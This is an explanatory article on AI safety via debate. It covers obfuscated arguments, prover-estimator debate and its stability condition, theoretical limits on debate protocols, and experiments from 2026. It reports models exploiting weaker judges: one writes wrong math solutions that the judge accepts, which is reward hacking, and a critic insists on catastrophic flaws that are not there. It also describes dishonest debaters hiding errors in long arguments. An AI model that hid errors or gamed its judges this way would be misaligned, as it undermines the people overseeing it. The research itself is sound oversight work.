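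Checking a few steps of a long argument hardly helps. Suppose the judge thinks that a twenty-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one error. Finding that one randomly chosen step is right raises the judge's confidence in the argument from 50 to 51 percent. Confidence rises to 67 percent after ten different steps and reaches 95 percent only after nineteen. If the argument has a thousand steps, finding ten of them right raises confidence only to 50.3 percent.

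The judge could learn more from the debaters' failure to find an error only by knowing whether they would have found one if it were there. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing them. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that it has no factor below some number X and no factor above X. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which could use that ability to factor the number. The dishonest debater can reply that the proof behind the quick test must also contain a mistake somewhere.

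A judge might notice the flaw in this reply. Mathematicians can usually check the steps of a short proof, so their failure to find a mistake is good evidence that there isn't one. But nobody can easily find the factors of RSA-2048, so failing to find one in either range is only weak evidence that the range contains none. In the earlier formula for a rater who finds no error, the detection rate is high for the proof and almost zero for the claims about factors.

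In the physics debates, the honest debater had no such explanation. An experienced physicist may feel that an approach makes a problem needlessly messy, but a judge who hasn't solved many physics problems can't assess that feeling. The judge also can't reject arguments just for being long, because an expert may have good reason to be 90 percent confident in an answer and still need a very long argument to justify it in steps a layperson can follow.

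This evidence comes from a limited set of questions. Barnes and Christiano did not report how often obfuscated arguments won, and nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the faults. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate is reliable only when checking steps at random would reveal a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it takes many flaws to make it fail.

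One remedy is to have the first model write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge, so that the opponent can check them all. But according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a model may reach an answer through shortcuts it learned in training, and the same reasoning may be far too long for the model to write out in such steps.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a different remedy, *prover-estimator debate*, in 2025 and revised it in July 2026. One model, the prover, defends an answer. Its opponent, the estimator, no longer has to find the fault and only gives probabilities. The prover has to show where those probabilities are wrong.

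1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim in question is true. The prover receives a small starting reward if its answer matches a random draw made with that probability.
2. The prover states whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. These probabilities imply a new probability for the original claim.
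4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains points on average. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses points.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with that subclaim and the estimator's probability for it.
6. In the last round, a person's judgment takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

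The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and each round counts for more than the one before.

In the twenty-step argument with one error that neither model can locate, the estimator gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and each step a probability of 95 percent. These probabilities are consistent because the estimator gives weight only to combinations in which exactly one step is false. If the prover objects that 95 percent is too low for some step and a person then judges the step, the prover gains 0.05 points when the step is right and loses 0.95 when it is wrong. The step is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, so the average gain is zero. Objecting that 95 percent is too high also gains nothing on average.

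The prover could gain 0.95 points by identifying the false step, but doing so would expose the flaw in its own argument. It also gets no starting reward, because the estimator has rejected the conclusion. An error that nobody can find therefore counts against the prover, whereas in the original version of debate it counted against the honest opponent.

### Stable and unstable arguments

The estimator can give the same probabilities when all twenty steps are right. It is then off by only 5 percentage points on each step but completely wrong about the conclusion. Unless the estimator is penalized enough for small errors on the steps, it can benefit from rejecting a sound argument.

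Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by requiring arguments to be *stable*. Start with the correct verdict on every subclaim, and suppose that each verdict has at most a probability ε of being changed. The changes may depend on one another in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

A low ρ means that small doubts about the subclaims can cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. If an argument needs all of its n steps, ρ equals n, because the chance that at least one step is wrong can equal but not exceed the sum of each step's chance of being wrong.

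The paper's example of a stable argument is the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. Suppose 40 of 60 studies did. The claim fails only if at least 10 of those 40 are wrong, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 20 percent chance of failing, even if the errors coincide in the worst possible way.

Grouping the steps of a chain does not make it more stable. An argument with 1,024 steps can be split in half, then into quarters, and so on for ten rounds. Each split produces two subclaims that must both be true, so ρ is 2 in each round. Over ten rounds, these factors multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is the number of steps in the original argument.

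#### What the theorem proves

The main theorem shows that an honest prover scores at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ points on average, whatever the estimator does, if the prover can break the question into stable arguments and answer every subclaim correctly. Here d is the number of times the debate moves to a smaller claim. The theorem also shows that for any prover, some estimator limits the prover's average score to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, so a prover scores the most by answering correctly.

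Only the first half requires stability. A prover can't gain by giving unstable arguments for false conclusions, but it may also fail to gain by giving them for true ones. The protocol rejects a correct answer if the only arguments the prover can find for it are too unstable, because the protocol can't distinguish these from obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite mathematical proofs as an example of reasoning that depends precisely on each part. They suggest that debaters might prove mathematical claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

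The guarantee against false answers holds on average over many questions, so the protocol can still reward a wrong answer to a particular question. The estimator may also need far more computation than the prover if an argument has many subclaims at once. The paper's bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion billion for twenty. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it requires the correct answers, so nobody could run it. Training might or might not find such an estimator.

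An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using the conditional probabilities of the subclaims. The corrected definition uses their overall probabilities, which can be very different, as they are for the last step of an argument with exactly one error. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the theorem's error and are authors of the revised paper.

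### Barnes's objection

Barnes responded to the original version in the comments on a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes was impressed by the mathematics, but did not think the result should much change anyone's view on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes thought the protocol does not solve the examples that first revealed the problem. The stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all of its steps. The corrected definition also excludes long arguments of this kind, unless ρ is set so high that debate saves little work.

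Barnes had always seen the problem as how to accept sound arguments. A judge can easily avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but will then reject many good ones.

Irving agreed with Barnes's general assessment. He thought later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem, so he hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments. Nobody in the discussion answered Barnes's specific claim about the original examples.

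Barnes also mentioned reasons the problem might be less serious in practice. Obfuscated arguments may be hard to produce for most false claims. The honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

Under the stability condition, however, a second line of argument helps only to a limited extent. Suppose either of two ten-step arguments is enough to establish a conclusion. One error in each will defeat both. If errors always occur in such pairs, a 10 percent chance of error at each step can make the conclusion certain to fail, just as it can with a single ten-step argument. Independent errors would rarely coincide like this, but the condition allows for the worst case. An argument does better under the condition if its conclusion can survive several errors wherever they occur, as with the drug studies.

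### Limits on any debate protocol

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same kinds of argument. The first model breaks its claim into subclaims and states which of them are true. The opponent wins immediately if it can show that ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, so it doesn't need to know where the error is. The debate then continues with that subclaim.

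Suppose the first model falsely claims that most of 60 papers support a conclusion, and lists 40 as supporting it. At most 30 do, so at least 10 of the 40 are listed wrongly. The opponent has at least a one in four chance of picking one of those. If the debate has three such rounds, a false claim is exposed at least once in 64 debates on average. Checking everything could mean judging 216,000 claims (60³), so even several hundred debates would be far less work.

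This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee applies to every question, not just on average, and because honesty is each model's best strategy whatever the other does. But it still rejects delicate arguments. If the first model says that 50 of 99 papers support its conclusion, a single mistake would overturn the majority, so the opponent would have to check all 50.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if its only way to learn what a person would say is to ask about individual claims. For a twenty-step argument that needs every step, their bound implies that a checker must ask at least 16 questions to be right 90 percent of the time, whether the argument is sound or faulty. Help from an honest opponent can't reduce that number. Barnes and Christiano's difficulty therefore didn't come only from their rules. The limit matters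 less when checking every step takes little effort, as it does for a proof in Lean.

A similar limit applies without a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes ways for a single model to convince a checker that it has carried out a long task correctly. One method lets the checker examine only a few of the human judgments, as long as a small share of wrong judgments can't change the result. If the result depends on every judgment, the checker may have to examine them all. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless judges, but an argument that needs all of its steps still fails if one of them is false.

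### Experiments in 2026

No published experiment appears to have tested prover-estimator debate or repeated the physics debates with long arguments. Several experiments in 2026 tested simpler forms of debate.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve competition-style math problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions and the verdicts serving as its reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy reached 74.7 percent and stayed near that level, and the judge remained about as accurate as before. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 percent, so adding the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between that figure and the 72.6 percent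 peak.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. When its critiques had no length limit, it won on almost every problem, so the researchers limited them to 150 words. In a summary with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that even with limits, the critic used capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. They acknowledge that a length limit might also prevent the critic from explaining a real but subtle error.

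This experiment did not test whether debate can handle obfuscated arguments. The judge saw the whole written solution, the models did not narrow their dispute to a single step, and the reward depended on whether the final answer was right, not on the reasoning.

Debate can also help human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The participants' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Accuracy did not improve when people instead questioned a single model that argued for one of the statements. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a change that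 was not statistically significant.

These debates mostly concerned matters of fact, and each side had three turns of about 100 words, so a reader could take in the whole argument at once. Even in short debates, the way a model argues can mislead people. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) used 68 debates about detective puzzles with known solutions and found that arguments designed to trigger common biases could influence human judges.

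In the 2025 discussion, Barnes called for experiments with well-trained judges who study each debate closely. Barnes also wanted researchers to ask whether debate produces the right answer very reliably, not just whether it does significantly better than some alternative. An accuracy of 57.6 percent on a choice between two statements falls far short of that standard.
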